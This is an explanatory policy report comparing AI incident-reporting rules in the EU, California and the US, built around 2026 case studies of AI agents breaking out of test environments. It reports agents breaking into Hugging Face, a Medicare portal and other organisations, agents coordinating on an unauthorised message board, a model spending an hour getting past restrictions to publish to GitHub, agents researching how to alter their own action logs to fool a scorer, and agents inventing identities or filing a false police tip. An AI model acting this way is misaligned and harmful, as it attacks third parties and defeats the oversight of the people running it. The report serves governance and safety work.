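In September 2025 the Commission also published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents. It concerns a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so it doesn't settle what Article 55 requires.

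Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

The two systems have already produced different results. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, while California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold.

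### The White House's demand

CNA reported in September 2026 that AI developers have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Some broader laws can still apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. These laws protect investors and customers, so a company may have no clear duty to tell anyone if a model behaves alarmingly in a test but no data leaks and investors aren't affected.

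In October the White House demanded more of developers through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI that President Trump had just set up ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). The task force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

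But *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority. It can't legally require companies to report, or fine them for staying silent. The administration has other ways to pressure developers. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior defence official on the task force, threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate.

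A developer might well obey for that reason, but it would still have to decide what counts as an incident and whether "immediately" means after the event or after someone discovers it. Two companies could both believe they were complying while one reported ten times as many events as the other.

On 15 October the task force asked Michael to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Two days later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in about February 2027.

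Michael told the task force on 12 November that he had made progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. He had also promised to publish an overview of the laws that already apply to AI developers. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he said that without a framework the public trusts, Congress might write a law that could "kill the industry".

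Officials at the November meeting also discussed protecting companies that report, but accounts differ on whom this would protect. CNA describes options for encouraging providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious security incidents. If the protection covers AI developers, they might report incidents they would otherwise keep to themselves. But it could also shelter companies that skip safeguards to save money.

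The task force's work is separate from the accord that Trump and several AI companies signed in September. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that the accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reports. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed dates for putting the accord into effect. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives dates for hiring outside auditors, setting up internal controls and holding board reviews, but none for reporting incidents. The auditors could still help by finding incidents that a company missed or hid, but the accord leaves open whether the government would hear about them.

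### Control incidents and control near misses

The clearest federal definitions are in the voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that it wasn't instructed to take, and these compromise human oversight or its operator's explicit or implicit limits. A control near miss creates only a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

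The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system causes the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's network, but a control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. The National Law Review lists other examples from the document, including an agent that moves money without authorisation, contacts outsiders or misuses physical equipment.

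"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. In a prompt injection, for example, an agent might read a web page with a hidden command to send its password to a stranger, and obey. The agencies treat that action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident.

The distinction matters because the developer may need to change how it trains the model if an agent breaks a rule on its own, but filter what the agent reads if an outsider tricked it. Mixing the two kinds of event would make it harder to tell which problem is growing.

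But a company may not know which kind of event occurred until it has investigated. If it assumes that an attacker was responsible, it may never report an agent that acted on its own. A regulator could avoid this by asking companies to report any agent that crosses its limits and to add the cause later.

The practices ask developers to make any legally required reports, and also to voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority of a qualifying event. Under the slides' terms, this voluntary sharing is closer to information sharing than to incident reporting.

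The centre at NIST may struggle to analyse many reports. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research, and its officials have been asked to report informally to the White House. Developers might reasonably wonder who would read their reports and what would be done with them.

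NIST plans more guidance on incidents in which agents act in unintended ways, but its plan sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. Federal guidance could become enforceable under California law, which lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standards instead of the state's, and breaking them would violate California law. The October practices probably wouldn't qualify, because they make reporting voluntary, but Michael's standards might.

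### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report many early signals. According to the Gladewater Mirror, they would have seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Department of Commerce. Developers would have to report any attempt by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and any unauthorised access to its weights. They would also have to report evidence of some capabilities, such as a model's ability to speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself.

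These events would be reportable even if they hurt no one. The bill would therefore cover thefts of model weights that California's law leaves out, and perhaps some near misses, such as a failed attempt to evade oversight. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious reports.

Developers deliberately test whether their models will resist being shut down. If every such test result had to be reported, one developer could send hundreds of reports about behaviour it had provoked. Commerce would have to set thresholds after consulting developers and researchers, and the number of reports would depend largely on whether it excluded these tests, as California does. The question is hypothetical for now because the bill has stalled in Congress, according to Delo.

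Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, large developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Requiring evaluators to report is a good idea, because a warning could reach the government even if the developer had dismissed it. But the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, so its value would depend partly on whether it defined an incident more broadly than they do.

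### Comparing the triggers

The table compares the laws in force in December 2026 with the federal demand, the voluntary practices and Moran's bill.

| Text | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | No, but deception that raises catastrophic risk counts without harm |
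| EU, Article 55 and the Code of Practice | A serious incident that leads to harm. The code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | None set by law | Unclear |
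| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | A control incident or control near miss | None for voluntary reports | Centres at NIST and the NSA | None | Yes |
| Moran's bill (not law) | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to evade oversight, access to weights and other events | Seven days from discovery | Department of Commerce | None in the announcement | Some, such as failed attempts to evade oversight |

Suppose an AI agent taking a coding test finds a password that someone left in the test environment by mistake. It uses the password to enter the company's main network and starts copying its own weights to an outside server. A monitor cuts the connection after the agent has copied a tenth of the weights, and nobody is hurt.

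In California the developer probably wouldn't have to report this. If the agent had also falsified a log to hide the transfer, the deception clause might apply, but only if the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that had signed the European code might have to report within five days, though it could argue that the agent hadn't really taken the weights. Under the federal practices this would be a control incident, which the developer could report voluntarily. Moran's bill would probably require a report within seven days.

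Now suppose the password had expired, so the agent tried it and couldn't log in. This could be a control near miss, but neither California nor the European Union would clearly require a report. If the agent had tried the password because of a hidden command on a web page, it wouldn't count as a control near miss under the federal practices, even though the company would have made the same mistake of leaving a password where an agent could find it.

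## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems, which the AI developers had not intended. The public learned of these and similar incidents from the AI companies, a victim, government evaluators and independent researchers. GovAI sees this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting systems some governments already had.

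The delay in each case has two parts. The detection lag is the time until the organisation running the agent notices what it did. The disclosure lag is the time from then until the organisation tells whoever was affected. A reporting deadline can shorten only the disclosure lag, because an organisation can't report what it doesn't know about.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents struggling with the hacking tasks got online and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

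Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI system was responsible. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know whose AI system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

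OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the hacking test. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

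Each company held part of the evidence, and they made the connection within a day of comparing it. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to detect it, and about one more day to disclose it.

### The earlier signals inside OpenAI

Those eight days leave out the weeks in which OpenAI's agents had already been exceeding their limits. Agents in training and testing were supposed to work separately and, in many cases, offline. On 12 May one of them left a message for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages, and this grew into a message board. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed:

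| Date | Days before the break-in | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 46 | Agents used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know its significance |
| 27 June | 14 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
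| 5 July | 6 | The server had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, removed the agents' access, closed the known hole and told the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July |

Some of the warning signs involved Hugging Face, the eventual victim of the July break-in. On 13 May an agent searched for a file using somebody else's Hugging Face credential that was already exposed online. On 26 May other agents used exposed credentials to create pages on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the events of 26 May were connected to the break-in, but those events showed that its agents would use strangers' accounts to finish a task.

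People did act on the warnings, but too narrowly. In July the responders repaired the server, which cleared the message board as a side effect. The tests restarted two days later, which made sense if the problem was a faulty server, but much less if it was a group of agents that shared discoveries and would look for another way out. The agents were back online by 8 July. As at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, some people in the company had seen part of the danger, but those who needed the information didn't have it.

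Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals could, in hindsight, have led it to respond sooner. Hindsight makes the June decision look worse, since the alert could easily have seemed normal to on-call staff watching agents behave like hackers in a hacking test. But the staff had also learned that the agents were using an unauthorised message board, which the test did not call for.

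Almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI chose the period the researchers studied, which began on 26 June, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process. No outsider has therefore published an investigation of why the May observation went no further.

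OpenAI could probably have noticed the incident sooner. It ran the agents in the hacking test without the automatic review system it uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran that system on records from the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. This doesn't show how many false alarms the system would have raised on OpenAI's other tests, where most of the activity would have been harmless.

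OpenAI had responded more thoroughly to problems with a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this model, during limited internal use, kept looking for ways around its restrictions when earlier models would have stopped. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions, and then restored limited access.

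In one of those incidents, the model was supposed to post its results only to OpenAI's internal chat. It spent about an hour getting past its restrictions and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The company quickly closed the entry, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. To them, the entry would have looked like an ordinary contribution from a colleague.

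OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention by the model since restoring access several weeks earlier. That may be true of that model, but over the same weeks other agents in OpenAI's tests took over a server and broke into another company. The new safeguards protected one project, and the hacking tests ran without comparable ones.

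### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Services Australia website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved files that were not public. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. The break-in took place early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in by the Australian date and 84 by the American one.

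OpenAI sent the email to an address the public can use to report security problems. Nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. The institute heard only after somebody in a minister's office pointed out that people would ask when the institute had been told.

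Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, so the government was responsible for some of the 14 days between the email and the disclosure. The agency's security chief had also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. It is reasonable to keep a weakness quiet until it is fixed, but there was less need for that once the site went offline on 15 September.

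Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He said it had since learned that telling people early is better, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

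The case is awkward for regulators because OpenAI learned of the break-in only by searching its old records. It took about a month to tell the Australians, which is hard to defend, but a company that had never searched would have had nothing to apologise for. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search covers testing back to November 2025. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on the search.

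### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic also checked its old records, reviewing more than 141,000 test runs and finding three in which its models had hacked real organisations (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). It announced this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) dated the earliest tests to April.

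Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August. Irregular, the contractor running Meta's test, said the cause was a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular had also run the tests in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. Google confirmed those break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

The three developers therefore shared a supplier, and the same problem affected at least two of them. American offshore rules address this situation by requiring operators to tell the manufacturer about a faulty blowout preventer. If somebody had noticed the problem during the first test in April, a warning to Irregular's other customers might have prevented some of the later break-ins.

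Not every incident involved hacking. On 18 July an Anthropic model that was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The form was marked as spam, so no detective received the false tip. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October. The incident is a clear near miss on the older scale, because a false lead could have wasted detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion.

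### Outside evaluators and researchers

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, detected its own incident much faster. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a hacking test 122 times on seven models. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that in ten of those runs an agent took action against real targets outside the test. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

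The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute published its findings on 4 August. On 23 October Anthropic added that its model had been very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people. This may matter more for safety than the earlier findings, but it took almost three months to become public, so a regulator that accepted a quick first report would still need to ask for a later one.

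Transluce, a research lab, looks for AI agents by studying the traces they leave on the public internet. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the lab examined thousands of requests to a public web security service and found agent activity as early as 6 March. Some agents had probed a university library and a site for American public data, apparently without getting in. There were also failed attempts on Canada's national archive in May and June, and Transluce informed the Canadian government roughly four months after the first one. The traces looked like the work of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute them.

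The owner of a targeted website can also publish a report, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did after three events in October involving a company called Trajectory Labs. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes agents that probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation of the agents' behaviour. The agents accessed no private data. None of the laws on AI developers required Epoch to publish this, because Epoch was the target and nobody was hurt. A regulator can't count on other victims to describe failed attacks, because a bank, for example, might worry about alarming its customers.

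### The two lags

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the organisation running the agent knew | When it told the affected party | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 19 July (8 days) | 20 July (1 day later) | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a review | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | 10 September (at least 29 days later) | 24 September |
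| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Apparently Anthropic, in a review | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July (three to four months after the first) |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | Unclear | By 9 October | Unclear | 9 October (83 days) |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | By 18 September | Unclear | 18 September (110 to 140 days) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | Apparently the institute | 28 July (up to 3 days) | Unclear | 4 August (7 days later) |

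In the Medicare case, faster detection would have saved more time than a reporting deadline. A requirement to notify the agency within 72 hours of recording the breach would have cut OpenAI's disclosure lag from 29 days to three, and the total delay from 83 days to 57. If OpenAI had instead detected the breach in eight days, as it did with Hugging Face, and still taken 29 days to notify the agency, the total would have been 37 days. Doing both would have reduced it to 11 days.

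OpenAI gave notice about Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, so a reporting deadline would have made almost no difference. For Google, the effect of a deadline depends on when the company learned what its model had done. If it knew in May, nearly all the delay came between discovery and disclosure, and a deadline could have removed most of it. If it found out in September, a deadline would not have shortened the delay.

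Starting the deadline at the event wouldn't solve the problem, because a 72-hour limit on the Medicare breach would have expired on 22 June, about seven weeks before OpenAI recorded it. A company can also delay the start of a deadline it sets for itself. In September, OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation, which leaves OpenAI to decide when an incident is ready.

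### How the reporting laws performed

GovAI reports that California officials put the Hugging Face break-in below the state's threshold. That was a fair reading of the law, because although OpenAI lost control of its agents, nobody was hurt, and the agents took passwords and code rather than a model's weights.

The deception clause comes closest to applying, because it doesn't require harm. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, since this test measured hacking. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls. The deception must also show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. An official could argue that 700 agents attacking a company without instructions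 is good evidence of that.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. A law intended to alert the government to emerging dangers did not require a report of it, so its reporting threshold seems too high for that purpose, even if officials applied it correctly.

OpenAI's notice to the European Union's authorities suggests that the European system can receive such a report. It is weaker evidence that the system required one, because a cautious company may notify a regulator when it is unsure whether it must. GovAI also points out that the European rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with one another.

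Neither law was likely to require reports of the earlier signals. Even if California's threshold had covered the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it and could have waited until 12 July, when its agents were already inside Hugging Face. The report would have been due on 4 July under the seven-day limit in Representative Moran's bill, and on 30 June under a 72-hour limit. Either deadline would have left a regulator between one and two weeks to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the test.

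Reporting the late-May observation would have given a regulator much more time. Even with a 15-day deadline, the report would have arrived by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. Under the federal definitions published in October, agents reaching the internet against their operator's restrictions would probably count as a control incident, although reporting it would still be voluntary. The team that saw the agents do this would also have had to recognise that it mattered and tell whoever in the company files the reports.

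### Incidents that remain unknown

The known incidents are a selected sample. The table lists six cases, but OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. Most of the known cases surfaced after the Hugging Face break-in, when companies were reviewing old records and journalists were asking questions, so their timing doesn't show that agents began misbehaving more often that summer.

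The counts also don't show which company is safest. OpenAI may have more known incidents partly because it has searched more of its records. A company with no known incidents may have careful agents, or it may not have looked. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get around website restrictions, and none of the three appears in the table. It also lists a case in which neither the model nor its operator is known.

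The rates differ just as much, but they measure different things. Anthropic found three break-ins among more than 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. The British institute found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, or one in 12. It counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, and it had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some safeguards.

Comparing the results of two searches could help to roughly estimate how many incidents have been missed. Suppose a developer's own review finds 60 incidents, and outside researchers working from public traces find 20, of which 15 are also on the developer's list. If the searches were independent, the developer's 15 out of 20 would suggest that it had found about three-quarters of all incidents, so the total would be about 80. The true number would probably be higher, because incidents that are hard to notice are likely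 to escape both searches. To make this estimate, the researchers would need to see the developer's full list, including incidents it had reported only to the organisations affected.

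## Sharing reports without exposing trade secrets

A developer that gave outside researchers its full list of incidents would also reveal information about its models, security and mistakes. Some of this could help a competitor, a hacker, or a lawyer suing the company. Companies tend to call all of it confidential, but the law protects some of their reasons for secrecy much better than others.

### Four reasons for secrecy

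A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, such as how a developer trains its models. In the United States, anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

Security-sensitive detail is information that would help someone repeat an attack, such as the location of an unfixed vulnerability. Governments can usually withhold this too, although the exemption depends on the kind of record. Such detail often needs to stay secret only briefly, because describing a vulnerability does much less harm once everyone has fixed it.

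Companies also worry about legal liability, because an injured person's lawyer may use a report to prove the company knew about a danger. The law generally keeps a company's conversations with its lawyers private, but not the facts of what happened, because courts need evidence to decide who should pay.

Finally, no general rule lets a company hide facts just because they would damage its reputation, but the Freedom of Information Act can give it some protection indirectly. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that commercial information can count as confidential under the Act if its owner normally keeps it private, even without proof that releasing it would cause competitive harm. An agency might therefore withhold an embarrassing incident report that contains no trade secrets.

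*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists all four among the obstacles to reporting on AI. It adds that developers may hold back unless they know their competitors are taking the same risk. Each obstacle needs a different remedy. Deleting the training method from a report protects a trade secret but doesn't prevent a lawsuit, and a promise of legal immunity doesn't stop a hacker from reading about an unfixed security flaw.

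### Statistical confidentiality offshore

According to the National Academies, when offshore companies discussed pooling their near-miss reports, they feared that outsiders would obtain the reports through the Freedom of Information Act or that the regulator would read them directly. SafeOCS, the reporting programme run by the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, addresses both fears with the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) of 2002.

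Under this law, a statistical agency promises to use what it collects only for statistics. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests and immune from legal process (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025). An employee who breaks confidentiality faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. According to SafeOCS's *FAQs*, no court can demand a copy of a report or admit one as evidence. The law therefore reduces the legal risk of reporting as well as protecting trade secrets. It presumably doesn't cover a company's ordinary maintenance records of a failure the company has reported.

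Confidentiality limits what the regulator can learn. When SafeOCS receives a compulsory report of an equipment failure, it emails the offshore regulator, BSEE, only the date, the company's name and number, and a reference number. BSEE can check that the company reported, but can't see what failed. If the same type of valve failed four times in a month on one company's platforms, SafeOCS analysts could notice, but they couldn't tell BSEE which platforms to inspect unless the company agreed.

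BSEE ended this arrangement for blowout preventers in 2023, when it began collecting those reports itself. A regulator that is told only that a report exists may soon want to read it.

BSEE also can't use the raw data to write new rules, so it must rely on what the bureau publishes. SafeOCS (2026) mentions a recent special report on one type of valve that shuts off a well below the surface. A report like that can show companies that a fault is common without naming anyone. The bureau uses the same law to protect reports of near misses on ships and on Washington's public transport (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, *Confidentiality and Safety Data*, 2025).

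### Voluntary reports in aviation

The FAA also promises confidentiality but keeps more freedom to act on what it learns. *14 CFR Part 193* covers safety information that people or companies submit voluntarily. Before protecting a type of information, the FAA must find, among other things, that disclosure would discourage people from providing it and that secrecy is consistent with the agency's own safety duties. The FAA then refuses freedom-of-information requests for that information, and other agencies can see it only if they promise in writing to protect it.

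The FAA may still reveal protected information to correct a dangerous condition that nobody has fixed, or to help a criminal investigation. If it warns a manufacturer about a faulty part, the manufacturer may share the information only with people who need it to deal with the problem. These rules suit urgent warnings better than CIPSEA's do, because the FAA can identify exactly which part is failing.

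But the protection doesn't cover information that a law requires companies to report, so a compulsory system would need its own confidentiality rule. It also does little to keep reports out of lawsuits, as the airline Comair discovered.

In August 2006 a Comair flight took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. In the lawsuit that followed, the plaintiffs asked for reports that employees had made under ASAP, the programme in which staff report to both their airline and the FAA. The FAA's *Order 8000.82* (2003) had extended the agency's protection to most of these reports. Comair argued that ASAP would "wither and die" if courts could order the reports' release.

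Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains why the airline lost. Congress had meant only to stop the reports from becoming public, and the plaintiffs could read them under a court order that kept them confidential. According to Claims Journal (2008), the judge said that Congress or the FAA would have to change the rules to keep plaintiffs from obtaining the reports. Southwest Airlines had told the court that employees would be much less likely to report problems if reporting could draw them into a lawsuit.

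ASAP survived the ruling, and the FAA was still issuing guidance on it in 2020. But nobody can count the reports that employees decided not to write after the ruling. The Flight Safety Foundation proposed a compromise in which courts would allow access only if the person suing showed a particular need for the reports and couldn't get a fair trial without them. That seems better than complete immunity, which could leave an injured person with no way to prove a good case.

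### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities took another approach and shared reports with one another but hid them from the public. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after Three Mile Island. INPO tells plant owners about problems at other plants and solutions that have worked, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*. An account held by the NRC says INPO's early reporting network included the companies that supplied the reactors. Through such a network, Bert Dunn's warning about the emergency pumps could have reached people outside Babcock & Wilcox.

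INPO also has people from the industry review each plant. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the results. The chairman of one utility said that he always knew what was going on at his company's two Michigan reactors, but knew less about two of its coal units in Ohio. Because the executive in charge of a bad plant has to face the other chief executives, concern for reputation, which is usually a reason to hide problems, becomes a reason to fix them.

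Insurance adds to this pressure. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, provides essentially all the property insurance for US nuclear utilities. The utilities therefore share the cost of each other's accidents. The insurer has also reportedly considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Utilities had reason to cooperate even without insurance. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that they recognised that the actions of one affected them all.

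The drawback of this openness between members is that outsiders can't check the results. The NRC (2019) said that under its agreement with INPO it did not receive the reports that plants exchange on INPO's network, although it does use INPO's data on equipment failures. This matters less because INPO's system supplements compulsory reporting. Plants must still send the NRC their own event reports, which the public can read. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities most of the credit for the industry's improvement.

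AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. Many utilities sell electricity in different places, so one loses little by telling another about a faulty pump. AI developers compete for the same customers and have no shared insurer comparable to the utilities'. A voluntary organization also depends on newcomers joining, and Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear start-ups were balking at INPO membership.

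### When rivals may talk to each other

Competition law adds another difficulty when the companies sharing reports are rivals. In the United States and the European Union, competitors may not agree to fix prices or restrict supply. Exchanging sensitive information can also be unlawful if it weakens competition, even without an explicit agreement.

Most safety information raises little concern. Knowing that a rival's agent escaped through a server for software packages doesn't help a developer set its prices. But an incident report can also mention a release date, a large customer or how much computing power the company will have next year. A developer that learns its rival's next model will be three months late might decide to keep its own prices high until that model is released.

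Developers could also be tempted to agree that none of them will release a model until all of them have fixed a fault. That might be good for safety, but it would be an agreement between competitors to restrict supply, and courts may not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. A government order to delay release would carry less legal risk, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

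An exchange can reduce the risk by keeping safety data separate from prices and business plans. A neutral intermediary would receive the full reports and remove details of prices, customers, release dates and computing plans before passing anything on. The companies would send safety engineers rather than sales staff to meetings, and a lawyer would stop any discussion of business plans. Each company would decide for itself what to change.

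US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. A 2015 law exempted certain such exchanges from federal competition law. But an AI agent that falsifies a log without attacking anyone might not count as a cyber threat. Congress also set the law to expire in 2025 and then extended it for only months at a time, so a company relying on it would need to check that it was still in force.

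Some standard precautions for sharing information would suit AI badly, as older guidance on surveys of prices and wages in health care shows. It gave hospitals a safe harbour if a third party ran the survey, the data were over three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023, and it never applied to safety reports. If AI developers followed it, an observation from late May, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission, couldn't be shared with rivals until late August, more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face. And if there were only five developers and one didn't take part, the others couldn't share any figures.

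### Why removing the name isn't enough

De-identification works well for pilots because there are so many of them, but much less well for frontier developers. Suppose there are only five, and an intermediary circulates this report with the developer's name removed: "An agent escaped from a test that an outside contractor was running. The developer fixed the fault before releasing the model the following month." Readers could probably identify the developer from the release date.

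| Developer | Used an outside contractor | Released a model the following month |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No |
| D | No | Yes |
| E | No | No |

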